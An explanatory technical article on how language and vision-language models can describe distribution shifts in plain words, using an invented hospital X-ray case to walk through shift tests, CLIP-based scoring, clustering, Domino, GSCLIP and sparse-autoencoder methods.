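# Describing distribution shift in natural language with vision-language and language models

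## What a shift alarm leaves unexplained

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. Accuracy measured in testing holds only for data that resemble the test data, so teams that run such models often compare recent inputs, called the deployment set, with a reference set. The reference set is a stored sample from normal conditions, usually the validation data or data from an early period of use. If a statistical test indicates that the two sets probably come from different distributions, the team gets a shift alarm. The alarm does not include a description of what changed. Since 2022, researchers have built systems meant to describe the change in plain words, using language models and vision-language models (VLMs), which handle images and text together.

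The running example is an invented case in which a hospital uses a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most of its reference images come from the radiology department, where patients stand for one picture taken from back to front (the posteroanterior or PA view) and one from the side (the lateral view). About 10% are portable scans, which are single views taken with a machine that staff wheel to the bed of a patient too ill to stand. Then the hospital opens a second intensive care ward, and the share of portable scans rises to 35%. Nobody tells the team that maintains the classifier about the new ward, and the team receives only a monitoring page with a p-value of 0.001.

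### What the test takes in and gives out

A two-sample test takes two datasets and returns a p-value for the null hypothesis that both follow the same distribution, $p(x) = q(x')$. Most tests work poorly on raw images, which have too many dimensions, so practitioners usually reduce each image to a small vector first. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of the test on image data with simulated shifts and found that the outputs of a trained classifier worked best as the vector.

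A popular statistic for such vectors is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With $m$ reference images $x_i$, $n$ deployment images $x'_j$ and a similarity function $\kappa$ that is near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j).$$

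This statistic adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are about as similar between sets as within them, so the statistic is near zero. A permutation test then pools the images, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. For the hospital's films, about one random split in a thousand gives a value at least as large as the split by date.

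Another way to detect a shift is to train a classifier on half of the data to tell reference images from deployment images, then check whether its accuracy on the other half is above the 50% expected by chance.

A shift test reduces thousands of images to a single number. A p-value of 0.001 could result from more portable scans, a new detector with different contrast, a text marker in the corner of every film, or an older group of patients. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the shift either, since with enough images even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) describes a rejection as meaning that the samples likely come from different distributions, which doesn't specify how they differ.

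Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022) motivated *GSCLIP* with the complaint that existing monitoring reported whether a shift had occurred but gave little insight into what it was. In *LatentDiff*, Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) made a similar complaint that tests on the outputs of modern image models can handle large datasets but reveal little about how the datasets differ. According to *Towards Explaining Image-Based Distribution Shifts*, work that stops at detection assumes that a human operator can understand and handle the detected shift. In the hospital, this operator would have to open several hundred films and guess what had changed.

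Using a model that connects images with language doesn't by itself explain a shift. Heng and Soh, in *Detecting Covariate Shifts with Vision-Language Foundation Models*, applied such a model to six shifted versions of the ImageNet photo collection and reported better detection than older supervised methods, but their task was still to detect shifts rather than describe them.

Sometimes an ordinary database query is enough to explain the shift. If the hospital's records state which films came from a portable machine, counting them quickly answers the question. But records cover only what somebody thought to record. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, make this point about driving data, where timestamps, positions and existing labels confine the analysis to categories chosen in advance.

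The p-value also does not show whether the shift is harmful, because the test compares inputs and does not measure errors. Rabanser and colleagues note that distributions shift constantly and that many of the changes are benign. They treat detecting a shift, characterising it and judging whether it is harmful as separate goals, and most of their own work concerns detection. The team cannot measure the harm directly, since new films arrive without confirmed diagnoses. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, still describe detecting a loss of performance without labels as a challenge. Steinhardt, in *Distribution Shift Through the Lens of Explanations*, divides the problem into explaining the shift and explaining the model's behaviour under it. A description in words is part of explaining the shift. It might help the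 team make a good guess about harm, for example that the classifier does worse on portable films because they look different, but the team would still have to test that guess separately.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $p$ for the reference distribution, $q$ for the deployment distribution, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label.

- Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes while the relation of label to input stays fixed, so $q(x,y)=q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. The hospital sees more portable films, but any given film means what it meant before.
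- Label shift: the proportions of the labels change while each class looks the same as before, so $q(x,y)=q(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. A bad winter brings more pneumonia.
- Concept shift: the relation itself changes, so $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$. The radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, and a film that used to count as positive no longer does.

Real shifts mix these types. Patients who need a portable scan are sicker than those who can walk to the radiology department, so the new ward probably changes the share of pneumonia as well as the look of the films. Pure concept shift leaves the images unchanged, so a test on images alone can't detect it, and no description drawn from them can include it.

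### How a model compares an image with a phrase

Checking whether "portable chest X-ray" fits the deployment set better than the reference set requires a way to compare a phrase with an image. Most of the image systems use a joint image-text embedding, which maps images and sentences into one vector space. The best-known is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

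CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear projection into the shared space. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives an $N\times N$ table. The $N$ diagonal entries are the real pairs, and the other $N^2-N$ are wrong pairings. Training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs score high and the wrong ones low. The loss rewards picking the right text for each image out of the whole batch, and the right image for each text. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step compared the real pairs with more than a billion wrong pairings. They had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and found that the matching task trained the model far more efficiently.

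The similarity in that table is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an image embedding $e_x$ and a phrase embedding $e_y$,

$$\cos(e_x,e_y)=\frac{e_x\cdot e_y}{\lVert e_x\rVert\,\lVert e_y\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity depends on the directions of two embeddings, not their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the phrase has the embedding (4, 3) and an image has the embedding (3, 4). Their dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. An image at (4, −3) has a dot product of 7 with the phrase and a cosine of 0.28, so the phrase fits it much less well.

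This is convenient for describing shifts because it requires no labels and works with any phrase, including one that no one thought of before the alarm. The computer also needs to embed each image only once, so trying another phrase takes little compute. However, the model learned from web captions how well a phrase fits an image, and those captions may not have taught it what a portable film looks like.

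### What counts as a correct description

A description is correct if it is true more often of one set than of the other. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) defined the task this way for text. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the definition to images and named the task set difference captioning.

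There is more than one way to make "more often true" exact. The 2022 text system, known as D3, draws one text from each set and asks whether people would consider the text from the new set to be more of whatever the description states. The score is the share of such draws in which they would. This copes with comparisons such as "is longer in sentence length", which no single text satisfies on its own. Its successor D5, from Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, judges each text separately. With $T(h,x)$ between 0 and 1 for how certain human raters are that description $h$ holds of $x$, its validity is

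$$V(h)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}[T(h,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim B}[T(h,x)].$$

If the deployment set is $A$, the reference set is $B$ and the raters are always certain and right, "portable scan" has a validity of 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 in the hospital. It counts as correct even though most deployment images are not portable scans and some reference images are. A correct description can also cover very few images. Truetsch and colleagues imagine a fad for pink cars, where "pink cars" correctly describes what is new even though nearly all cars are still some other colour. Flora and colleagues require the concept to be substantially more prevalent in one set, but their definition doesn't specify how much more.

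A description of the shift has to compare the deployment set with a reference set, so that properties common to both drop out. "Chest X-ray" is true of every image in both hospital sets, so its validity is zero. A system that summarised only the deployment set would have no grounds to prefer "portable scan" to "chest X-ray" or "ribs visible". Truetsch and colleagues argue that descriptions without a reference set end up either trivial ("there are cars") or endless, because a large image collection has far too many properties to list.

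The answer depends partly on the choice of reference set. If the hospital bought its classifier and uses the vendor's validation data as the reference, the description may pick up differences between the vendor's hospitals and this one that existed on the first day. If the reference is the first three months of local use, those differences cancel and the new ward stands out. Swapping the sets also changes the right answer, to something like "PA and lateral views". A benchmark in *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes nearly this pair among its easy cases, with "single view chest radiograph" against "PA and lateral chest radiograph".

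Several descriptions of a shift can be correct at once. The new films are more often portable scans, but they probably also show more breathing tubes, more patients lying down and more fluid in the lungs. Each description would be true more often of the deployment set, but only "portable scan" comes close to telling the team what happened. Dunlap and colleagues had the same problem when they compared dining-table photographs from ImageNet with those from its later remake, ImageNetV2. "Birthday party" was a valid difference, but "people posing for a picture" separated the sets better. They prefer the description that separates the sets best, which is a sensible rule but not the only one. D5 adds a test of relevance to the user's goal, which excludes answers like "achieves higher scores" when the user wants to know how high-scoring essays differ in style from low-scoring ones. Its developers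 also warn that it finds correlation, not causation, so a description that separates the two sets perfectly may still name a side effect of the real change.

### From samples to a tested description

Most of the systems follow the same pipeline. They first select a small number of examples from each set, either at random or by picking those that a classifier most confidently assigns to one side. A proposer turns these into candidate descriptions, which come from a fixed list of concepts in some systems and from a language model in others. A scorer then checks each candidate on all the data, or on a much larger sample than the proposer received. Finally, a significance test discards candidates whose advantage could be due to chance. The systems separate proposing from scoring because the models that write good descriptions could not process whole datasets. D3's proposer received five texts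 from each side at a time, and the proposer in VisDiff, the system of Dunlap and colleagues, received twenty images from each. Such small samples produce many wrong guesses, so the scorer is essential. It is called a "verifier" in D3, a "selector" in GSCLIP, a "validator" in D5, and a "ranker" in VisDiff and RadDiff.

This line of work is recent. D3 for text and GSCLIP for images date from 2022, a year after CLIP, and D5 and VisDiff followed in 2023. Systems for particular domains and for much larger collections appeared in 2026. RadDiff, in January, adapted VisDiff to chest X-rays with models trained on medical data. LatentDiff, in May, moved most of the comparison into the embedding space so that it could handle millions of images and differences that affect only a few of them. In July, *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) showed that a simple method can handle a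 simple case. Subtracting ImageNet's average attribute scores from those of a collection of sketches put "colorless" and "gray" among the attributes that rose most. The driving study by Truetsch and colleagues, published in September, compares cropped pictures of single road users and objects because a whole street scene contains too many things for a useful description.

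## Finding and grouping the examples that changed

If none of the twenty deployment images that VisDiff's proposer receives shows the change, the proposer has nothing to go on. In the hospital, random selection works well enough, because about seven of twenty random deployment films are portable, against about two of twenty reference films. Rare changes are harder. Suppose that the hospital never opens a second ward but damages one of its X-ray detectors, and 1% of the deployment films now have a thin white line across them. The chance that twenty random films include at least one with the line is

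$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18.$$

Suppose a score ranks the films by how typical they are of deployment, and the top 5% contain 80% of the lined films. The concentration, the fraction of films that can show the difference, rises from 1% overall to 0.80 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 16% in the top 5%. Twenty films drawn at random from that top 5% include at least one lined film with probability $1-0.84^{20}\approx 0.97$.

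One lined film among twenty is easy to overlook, so the chance of getting three or more probably matters more. That chance is about 64% with the ranking and 0.1% without it. Even a poor ranking helps. If the top 5% held only 20% of the lined films, 4% of the films in it would be lined, and a sample of twenty from it would still have a 56% chance of including at least one.

### Ranking with a classifier

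The kind of classifier that detects a shift can also supply the ranking. For each image $x$ it outputs a probability $s(x)$ that the image came from the deployment set. Let $\pi$ be the deployment set's share of the pooled images. By Bayes' rule, the best possible classifier returns

$$s(x)=\frac{\pi\,q(x)}{\pi\,q(x)+(1-\pi)\,p(x)}.$$

Dividing $s(x)$ by $1-s(x)$ cancels the denominator and leaves

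$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The factor $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the same for every image, so sorting by $s(x)$ gives the same order as sorting by the density ratio $q(x)/p(x)$, which is how many times more common that kind of image is in deployment than in the reference set. For portable films in the original example, the ratio is 0.35/0.10 = 3.5. If the sets have the same size, the factor equals 1, and a classifier that could distinguish only portable films from standing ones (the PA and lateral views) would assign scores of 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.78 to portable films and 0.42 to standing films.

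A score of 0.78 doesn't make a film abnormal, since the hospital took portable films before the new ward opened too. Rabanser and colleagues say their classifier can identify images typical of the shift but can't show whether a single image is out of distribution. The classifier also needs a lot of data. In their experiments, it detected 21% of the simulated shifts from 100 deployment images and 67% from 10,000, while the best method detected 47% and 79% from the same numbers of images. Because a classifier can memorise its training images, the team should rank only images held back from training. They can then rank the rest with a second classifier trained with the halves swapped. D3 also uses a classifier to pick representative texts for its proposer.

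Rabanser and colleagues tried the ranking on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a supposedly random split into training and test images. Their test still signalled a shift, and many of the top-ranked test images were sixes. When they averaged the sixes in each set, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. A proposer that received only the top-ranked images would probably have written "the digit 6", which identifies the affected digit but doesn't describe how it changed. Seeing the change required comparing those images with ordinary sixes from the training set.

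The top of the ranking can also be misleading because the density ratio is largest where $p(x)$ is close to zero. A deployment image unlike anything in the reference set therefore ranks high, and one misfiled X-ray of a hand could outrank every portable film. Drawing twenty films at random from the top 5% is safer than taking the twenty highest. Random sampling doesn't help if every film has a printed date, because the hospital's two sets come from different periods. A classifier could then separate them almost perfectly by the date alone, and the ranking would have little to do with what the films show.

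### The witness function

The MMD statistic also yields a score for single images, called the witness function. For an image $t$ it is

$$w(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\kappa(x'_j,t)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\kappa(x_i,t),$$

or the image's average similarity to the deployment set minus its average similarity to the reference set. This connects directly to the shift alarm. Averaging $w$ over the deployment set and subtracting its average over the reference set gives back the squared MMD, apart from small terms that compare an image with itself. Deployment images with a high $w$ are therefore the ones that push the statistic up.

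Suppose two films have similarity 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Then every portable film has $w$ = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and every standing film has $w$ = 0.65 − 0.90 = −0.25. The value for portable films equals the validity of the description "portable scan" because, in this simple case, both are the difference in the share of portable films.

The classifier's score depends on a ratio of densities, while the witness function depends on a difference, so they can rank examples differently. If the new ward and the damaged detector arrive together, the lined films go from 0% to 1%. Their density ratio is infinite, so a good classifier ranks them above the portable films. Their witness value is at most about 0.01, far below the portable films' 0.25, so the witness function ranks the portable films first. The witness function is also much less sensitive to outliers, since a lone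 X-ray of a hand resembles almost nothing else. However, it can rank an important but rare change too low to be noticed.

The result depends on the similarity function too. Rabanser and colleagues set its width, meaning how far apart two images can be and still count as similar, from the median distance between pooled images. A thin white line may move a film's embedding by much less than that, so films with and without the line would count as nearly identical. But the witness function needs no training. Rather than use it to pick examples, Rabanser and colleagues looked for images whose removal would raise the p-value most, and they called the results unremarkable.

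### Comparing the shares of clusters

A ranking puts every change into one list, so lined films and portable films might appear among the same twenty examples. Clustering separates them if their embeddings are far enough apart. The usual procedure is to pool the embeddings of both sets, group them with an algorithm such as k-means, and calculate what share of each set falls into each group. K-means starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats.

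For the hospital, with 1,000 films in each set and five clusters, the result might look like this:

| Films in the cluster | Reference | Deployment | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA views | 48% | 34% | −14 | 0.7 |
| Lateral views | 40% | 29% | −11 | 0.7 |
| Portable, no breathing tube | 7% | 15% | +8 | 2.1 |
| Portable, breathing tube | 3% | 20% | +17 | 6.7 |
| Blurred standing films | 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.0 |

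K-means returns only numbered groups, so the labels in the left column were added for the reader. A team that described only the fastest-growing cluster would report breathing tubes. K-means also doesn't determine that five is the right number of clusters. Using four might have merged the two portable groups and led to the description "portable films".

Clustering has already been useful in a deployed monitor. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) clustered 500,000 search queries from an online design platform and assigned 1.3 million later queries to the same clusters. Their drift measure rose in the fifth week and stayed high, mostly because of one cluster of queries that were either gibberish or not in English. Someone had changed how the data pipeline handled such queries. This is a vendor's account of a single case, since most of the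 authors work at Fiddler AI, which offers the method in its monitoring platform. The cluster is still a good example of a group that no obvious phrase covers, because gibberish and non-English queries have little in common except that the platform processed them the same way.

Gupta and colleagues fit their clusters to the reference data alone, which makes each cluster's share of the data comparable from week to week. But a kind of film absent from the reference set gets no cluster of its own and is assigned to the nearest existing one. Pooling the reference and deployment data avoids this, but the clusters then change with every new deployment set. On three text datasets, more clusters made the measure more sensitive to drift, with little further gain beyond six to ten. That range is a reasonable guide for detection, but the result doesn't show whether a person could name the clusters. Fiddler's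 users asked for meaningful clusters, and the developers added representative examples and each cluster's most distinctive words.

### Domino

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) combines clustering with automatic naming to find slices, which are groups of images that share a property and on which a trained classifier does badly. Most of the procedure also applies to finding what changed between two datasets, although that is a different task.

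Domino first applies a joint image-text embedding to labelled images, such as CLIP for photographs or a model trained on X-rays and their reports. If the embeddings have more than about 256 dimensions, it compresses them to 128. It then fits a mixture model, a form of clustering in which each image belongs to each group with some probability. Write $z_i$ for an image's embedding, $y_i$ for its true label, $\hat y_i$ for the classifier's prediction and $S_j$ for membership of group $j$. Domino maximises

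$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{25} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

The embeddings in each group follow a normal distribution, and each group has its own proportions of labels and predictions. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating which groups each image belongs to and refitting the groups to those estimates.

Plain clustering of the hospital's films might put all portable films together. Domino would favour a narrower group, such as portable films that show pneumonia and that the classifier called healthy. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly it favours such groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10. Suppose 90% of one group's films have a certain label and 50% of another's do. For a film with that label, the label alone favours assigning it to the first group by a factor of 1.8. With $\gamma = 10$, that factor becomes $1.8^{10}$,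 or about 357. Without this increase, the embedding's many dimensions could outweigh the label. But with a high $\gamma$, the films in a group may look less alike.

After fitting 25 groups, Domino keeps those in which the proportions of predicted and true labels differ most. To name a group, it takes the group's average embedding $\bar e_{\text{group}}$, subtracts the average $\bar e_{\text{class}}$ of the most common class in the group, and picks the phrase whose embedding $e_t$ has the largest dot product with the result:

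$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\; e_t\cdot(\bar e_{\text{group}}-\bar e_{\text{class}}).$$

The subtraction removes what all X-rays of that class share, so "portable" can rank above "chest X-ray with pneumonia". The phrases come from a prepared list. For ImageNet, the list contained the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, each placed after "a photo of", and for X-rays it contained text from about 160,000 physician reports.

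Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 constructed cases, each with a known slice on which a classifier did badly. Domino found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and in the top ten in 49% to 57%. Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, which suggests that something like the white line would be hard to find too. For slices that arose from a misleading correlation, grouping images by true and predicted label worked better than the mixture model. The evidence that language helps with the grouping itself is also mixed. With real trained classifiers, CLIP embeddings of natural images were no better for finding slices than embeddings from a model trained only on images.

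Domino's clustering could be used for a shift if we replaced the true label with the set an image came from and dropped the prediction. The images in each group would then tend to look alike and come mostly from one set, and no film would need a diagnosis. The 1,235 cases cover only the version that groups errors, so how well this would work for a shift is unknown. The naming step also always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even for a group with no common property, such as a mix of gibberish and French.

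### Mapping one dataset onto the other

Cluster shares show a change in the mix of images, but they can miss a change within a cluster. If the hospital bought a new detector that altered the contrast of every film, each cluster might keep its share. For this reason, *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) uses two measures for each prototype, a typical example that stands for its neighbours. The first is the difference between the datasets in the share of examples that have it as their nearest prototype. The second is the difference in those examples' average distance from it, which could reveal the new contrast.

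A distance doesn't show what the change was. Kulinski and Inouye (2022), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, describe the change itself as a map $T$ that moves each reference point to a new position, so that the moved points resemble the deployment set. Many maps would do this, so they start from optimal transport, which picks the one with the smallest average squared distance moved. Even that map can be too complicated to understand, and they restrict it in one of two ways:

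- A k-sparse map changes at most $k$ features. The algorithm picks the $k$ features whose averages differ most between the sets and moves points only along those.
- A k-cluster map moves all points in a cluster by the same amount. The algorithm pairs each reference point with its optimal-transport partner, clusters the pairs, and computes the average move in each cluster. Clustering the two sets separately could produce groups that don't match.

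To help choose $k$, Kulinski and Inouye define

$$\text{PercentExplained}=1-\frac{W_2^2(T(P),Q)}{W_2^2(P,Q)},$$

where $P$ is the reference distribution, $Q$ is the deployment distribution, $T(P)$ is the reference distribution after the move and $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. A higher $k$ usually explains more but is harder to read.

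One study mapped men to women in US census data using age, education and income. On average, women had a 20% lower chance of earning more than $50,000. With four clusters, the largest gap was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the chance fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. The study also compared online comments about women with comments about men, using nearly 30,000 word-count features. Adding "man" and "men" and removing "woman" explained 10.8% of the difference when the changes could vary between comments, but only 2.6% when they were the same for every comment. These explanations are readable because the features, such as income or individual words, already have names.

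Maps like these are a poor fit for the hospital's original shift, in which only the proportions changed. If all standing films are at 0 on a line and all portable films are at 1, the average moves from 0.10 to 0.35. The simplest map therefore moves every film by 0.25, to positions where no real film lies, and explains 25% of the shift. Moving each group separately doesn't fix this, because the groups keep their sizes of 90% and 10%. Babbar and colleagues criticise the method for capturing only shifts in averages and for requiring datasets of equal size. Kulinski and Inouye warn that k-cluster maps can fail where no natural clusters exist, and that badly scaled features can mislead. For example, recording age in months instead of years would make age differences look much larger.

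For images, whose raw features are pixels, Kulinski and Inouye mostly do without a readable map. They trained an image generator to translate tissue slides between the styles of five hospitals, so that an operator can compare a slide with its translation. The pairs showed that each hospital stained its slides to a characteristic darkness, which was hard to see in unpaired samples. In a test on faces, however, a generator failed to turn people wearing hats into bald people, which is a change of content rather than style. Even with good pairs, the operator has to work out what changed and put it into words.

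## Candidates taken from a fixed list of concepts

After the team has used a ranking or a cluster to find the right films, it still has to describe the change in words. One way is to write all the candidate descriptions before looking at the data and then pick from that list, as Domino did with its 10,000 common words. GSCLIP, Zhu and colleagues' system, does this for two whole image sets and needs no training beyond CLIP's own.

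### How GSCLIP picks a sentence

GSCLIP gets its candidates by filling templates with words from a vocabulary and by generating sentences with GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. GPT-2 handles only text, so it generates the sentences without access to the images.

The system then pairs each sentence $s$ with its negation $\bar s$, for example "a portable chest X-ray" with "not a portable chest X-ray". Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a direction in CLIP's space, and each image has a position along it:

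$$u_s=\frac{e_s-e_{\bar s}}{\lVert e_s-e_{\bar s}\rVert},\qquad r_s(x)=e_x\cdot u_s.$$

As in Domino, the subtraction should remove what the two embeddings share. A t-test compares the average positions in the two sets. With $\bar r_q$ and $\bar r_p$ for the averages in the deployment and reference sets, $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_p^2$ for the variances, and $n$ and $m$ for the numbers of images, the statistic in its usual form is

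$$t_s=\frac{\bar r_q-\bar r_p}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2/n+\sigma_p^2/m}}.$$

GSCLIP converts this to a p-value and ranks the sentences, smallest p-value first.

Suppose that portable films average 0.10 along the "portable" direction and standing films average 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The hospital's reference set then averages 0.010 and its deployment set averages 0.035. With 1,000 films in each set, $t$ is about 8.7, which is very strong evidence that the two averages differ.

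An implementation must keep the sign of $r_s(x)$. If portable films had values of +0.05 and standing films −0.05, taking absolute values would give every film 0.05 and hide the shift. The sign of $t_s$ also matters because it shows which of the two sets the sentence fits better.

P-values shrink as datasets grow, but this hardly changes the order of the candidates, because GSCLIP scores them all on the same images. The ranking favors differences that are large relative to the scatter. Suppose the new films are also very slightly darker, by 0.005 along the direction for "a dark image", with a standard deviation of only 0.01. This gives a $t$ of about 11, so "a dark image" ranks above "portable" although the average moved only a fifth as far. The operator would read about a barely visible change in brightness first. With 25,000 films per set, the p-values for "portable" and every other strong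 candidate are too small for ordinary computer arithmetic and become exactly zero, so these candidates tie. Sorting by $t$ avoids the ties but still doesn't measure how many films changed.

The negation is a weaker point, at least in theory, because the web captions in CLIP's training data rarely mention what a picture lacks. If adding "not" moves every sentence in roughly the same direction, the directions for different candidates will partly coincide, and their scores will be hard to tell apart.

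### What 30% on MetaShift means

Zhu and colleagues tested GSCLIP on MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by object and context, such as cats on sofas and cats on beds. With 66 candidates on average, the top-ranked one was correct for 30% of dataset pairs. When GPT-2 supplied the candidates and synonyms counted as correct, the figure was 39%. Because the scoring changed along with the candidates, the higher figure doesn't show that GPT-2 wrote the better list.

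The scoring was also lenient because each pair has two true labels, one for each set, and an answer counted as correct if it matched either. In the hospital example, either "portable" or "standing" would count as correct, although a team would want both. Guessing at random from 66 candidates would succeed 3% of the time under this rule, so 30% is still far better than chance. GSCLIP's top five candidates included a correct one for 63% of pairs, compared with about 15% for random guessing. An operator who reads all five therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a correct label, but has to work out which one it is.

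Flora and colleagues later gave GSCLIP a much longer list, the 20,000 most common English words. These form about 200 million pairs, so they had to drop GSCLIP's original method of comparing candidates in pairs, but they kept the negation method. The test photographs shared one object, such as a dog, and between about 5% and 50% of each set also contained a second object absent from the other set. There were 15 dataset pairs for each of six shared objects, with one answer for each side. GSCLIP's first answer was exactly right in five of these 180 cases (2.78%), and the right word was among its top five in 12.2%. Flora and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the larger choice of words. It probably also mattered that many photographs in each set lacked the second object.

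These results suggest a tradeoff in choosing the length of the list. Ranking works well on a short list, but the answer may be missing from it. Lengthening the list makes it more likely to include the answer, but also adds thousands of near misses.

### A list learned from data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce the list itself. It is a small network that rewrites a larger model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common version. For an activation vector $a$ with $D$ numbers, the network computes

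$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $z$ has $M$ entries, where $M$ is often far larger than $D$, but TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that the reconstruction $\hat a$ is close to $a$. Because the network must rebuild each input from a few nonzero entries, many entries come to represent a single recognisable concept. Early examples from a small language model included "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

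The entries come without names, so researchers label each one by showing a language model some texts in which the feature is active and some in which it is not, and asking what the active texts have in common. The list is still fixed, because the features and their labels can exist before anyone compares two datasets, but nobody has to think of the concepts in advance.

Peng and colleagues discuss HypotheSAEs, a 2025 system by Movva and others that searches for features that predict a chosen outcome, such as how many readers click on a headline. The features for headlines included "protests or actions of dissent", and those for speeches in the US Congress included "the national debt or debt ceiling" and "a person named Katie or Kathryn". The same search would describe a distribution shift if the outcome were which dataset a text came from. An autoencoder trained on the data being studied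 learns concepts specific to that data, though some, such as the name Katie, are trivial.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared text datasets directly. They used an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. It has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 had labels. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Llama reads each document, and the SAE gives every feature a value at every token (a word or part of a word).
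2. The system keeps each feature's highest value in the document and records whether the feature was active at all.
3. For each feature, it subtracts the share of documents with that feature in one dataset from the share in the other.
4. It takes up to 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model writes fresh labels for them from examples in the data.
5. A language model merges the labels into at most ten descriptions, and another call to a model checks each description against every document.

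The third step is almost the definition of validity from D5, with an active feature in place of a human rater.

In the second step, longer documents give each feature more chances to activate. If a feature activates by mistake on one token in a thousand, it will appear in about 10% of 100-token reports and 26% of 300-token reports. If doctors began to write longer reports, hundreds of features could therefore appear in more reports even if the subject stayed the same. The check in the fifth step should remove many of these features, but by then they may have taken some of the 200 places.

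### Recovery, cost and repeatability

Jiang and colleagues first tested cases with known answers. In one, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot responses in each of 13 tones. In the other, film descriptions from one genre were compared with those from other genres. A language model compared the five features that differed most with the true answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average was 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. For a casual tone, the top feature was "casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", a nearly ideal match. For an "organized" tone, it was "Q/A transition points in educational content", which scored 0.5 but would confuse an operator who didn't already know the answer.

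A much simpler method did about as well. Jiang and colleagues gave both datasets to GPT-5 and asked for one sentence on the main difference, and its answers scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres. These tests show that SAE features can recover a known difference, but they give no reason to prefer these features when both datasets fit in one prompt.

The case for SAEs rests more on efficiency. Jiang and colleagues counted the tokens that each method processed in comparisons of chatbot responses where the right answer wasn't known. Both alternatives had a language model list differences between individual responses, after which one summarised the lists and the other clustered them.

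| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several frontier models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| A fine-tuned model and its original | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| With and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The reduction in tokens ranges from twofold to eightfold, and it nears eightfold only when many models are compared, because the SAE processes each response once and reuses the result. A shift alarm compares two sets, which is closer to the last two rows, where the reduction is about twofold. The SAE's advantage in quality also appeared only with many models, where the check confirmed its descriptions more often and together they covered more of what was distinctive. With two models, its descriptions were confirmed about as often and covered about as much or slightly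 less. A hospital that compares each new month with the same reference set would get some of the reuse benefit, since it would have to encode the reference reports only once. The token counts exclude training the SAE, which already existed.

The language-model methods also relied on pairs of responses to the same prompt. A monitoring team's reference and deployment data have no such pairs, so the methods would need another way to choose what to compare.

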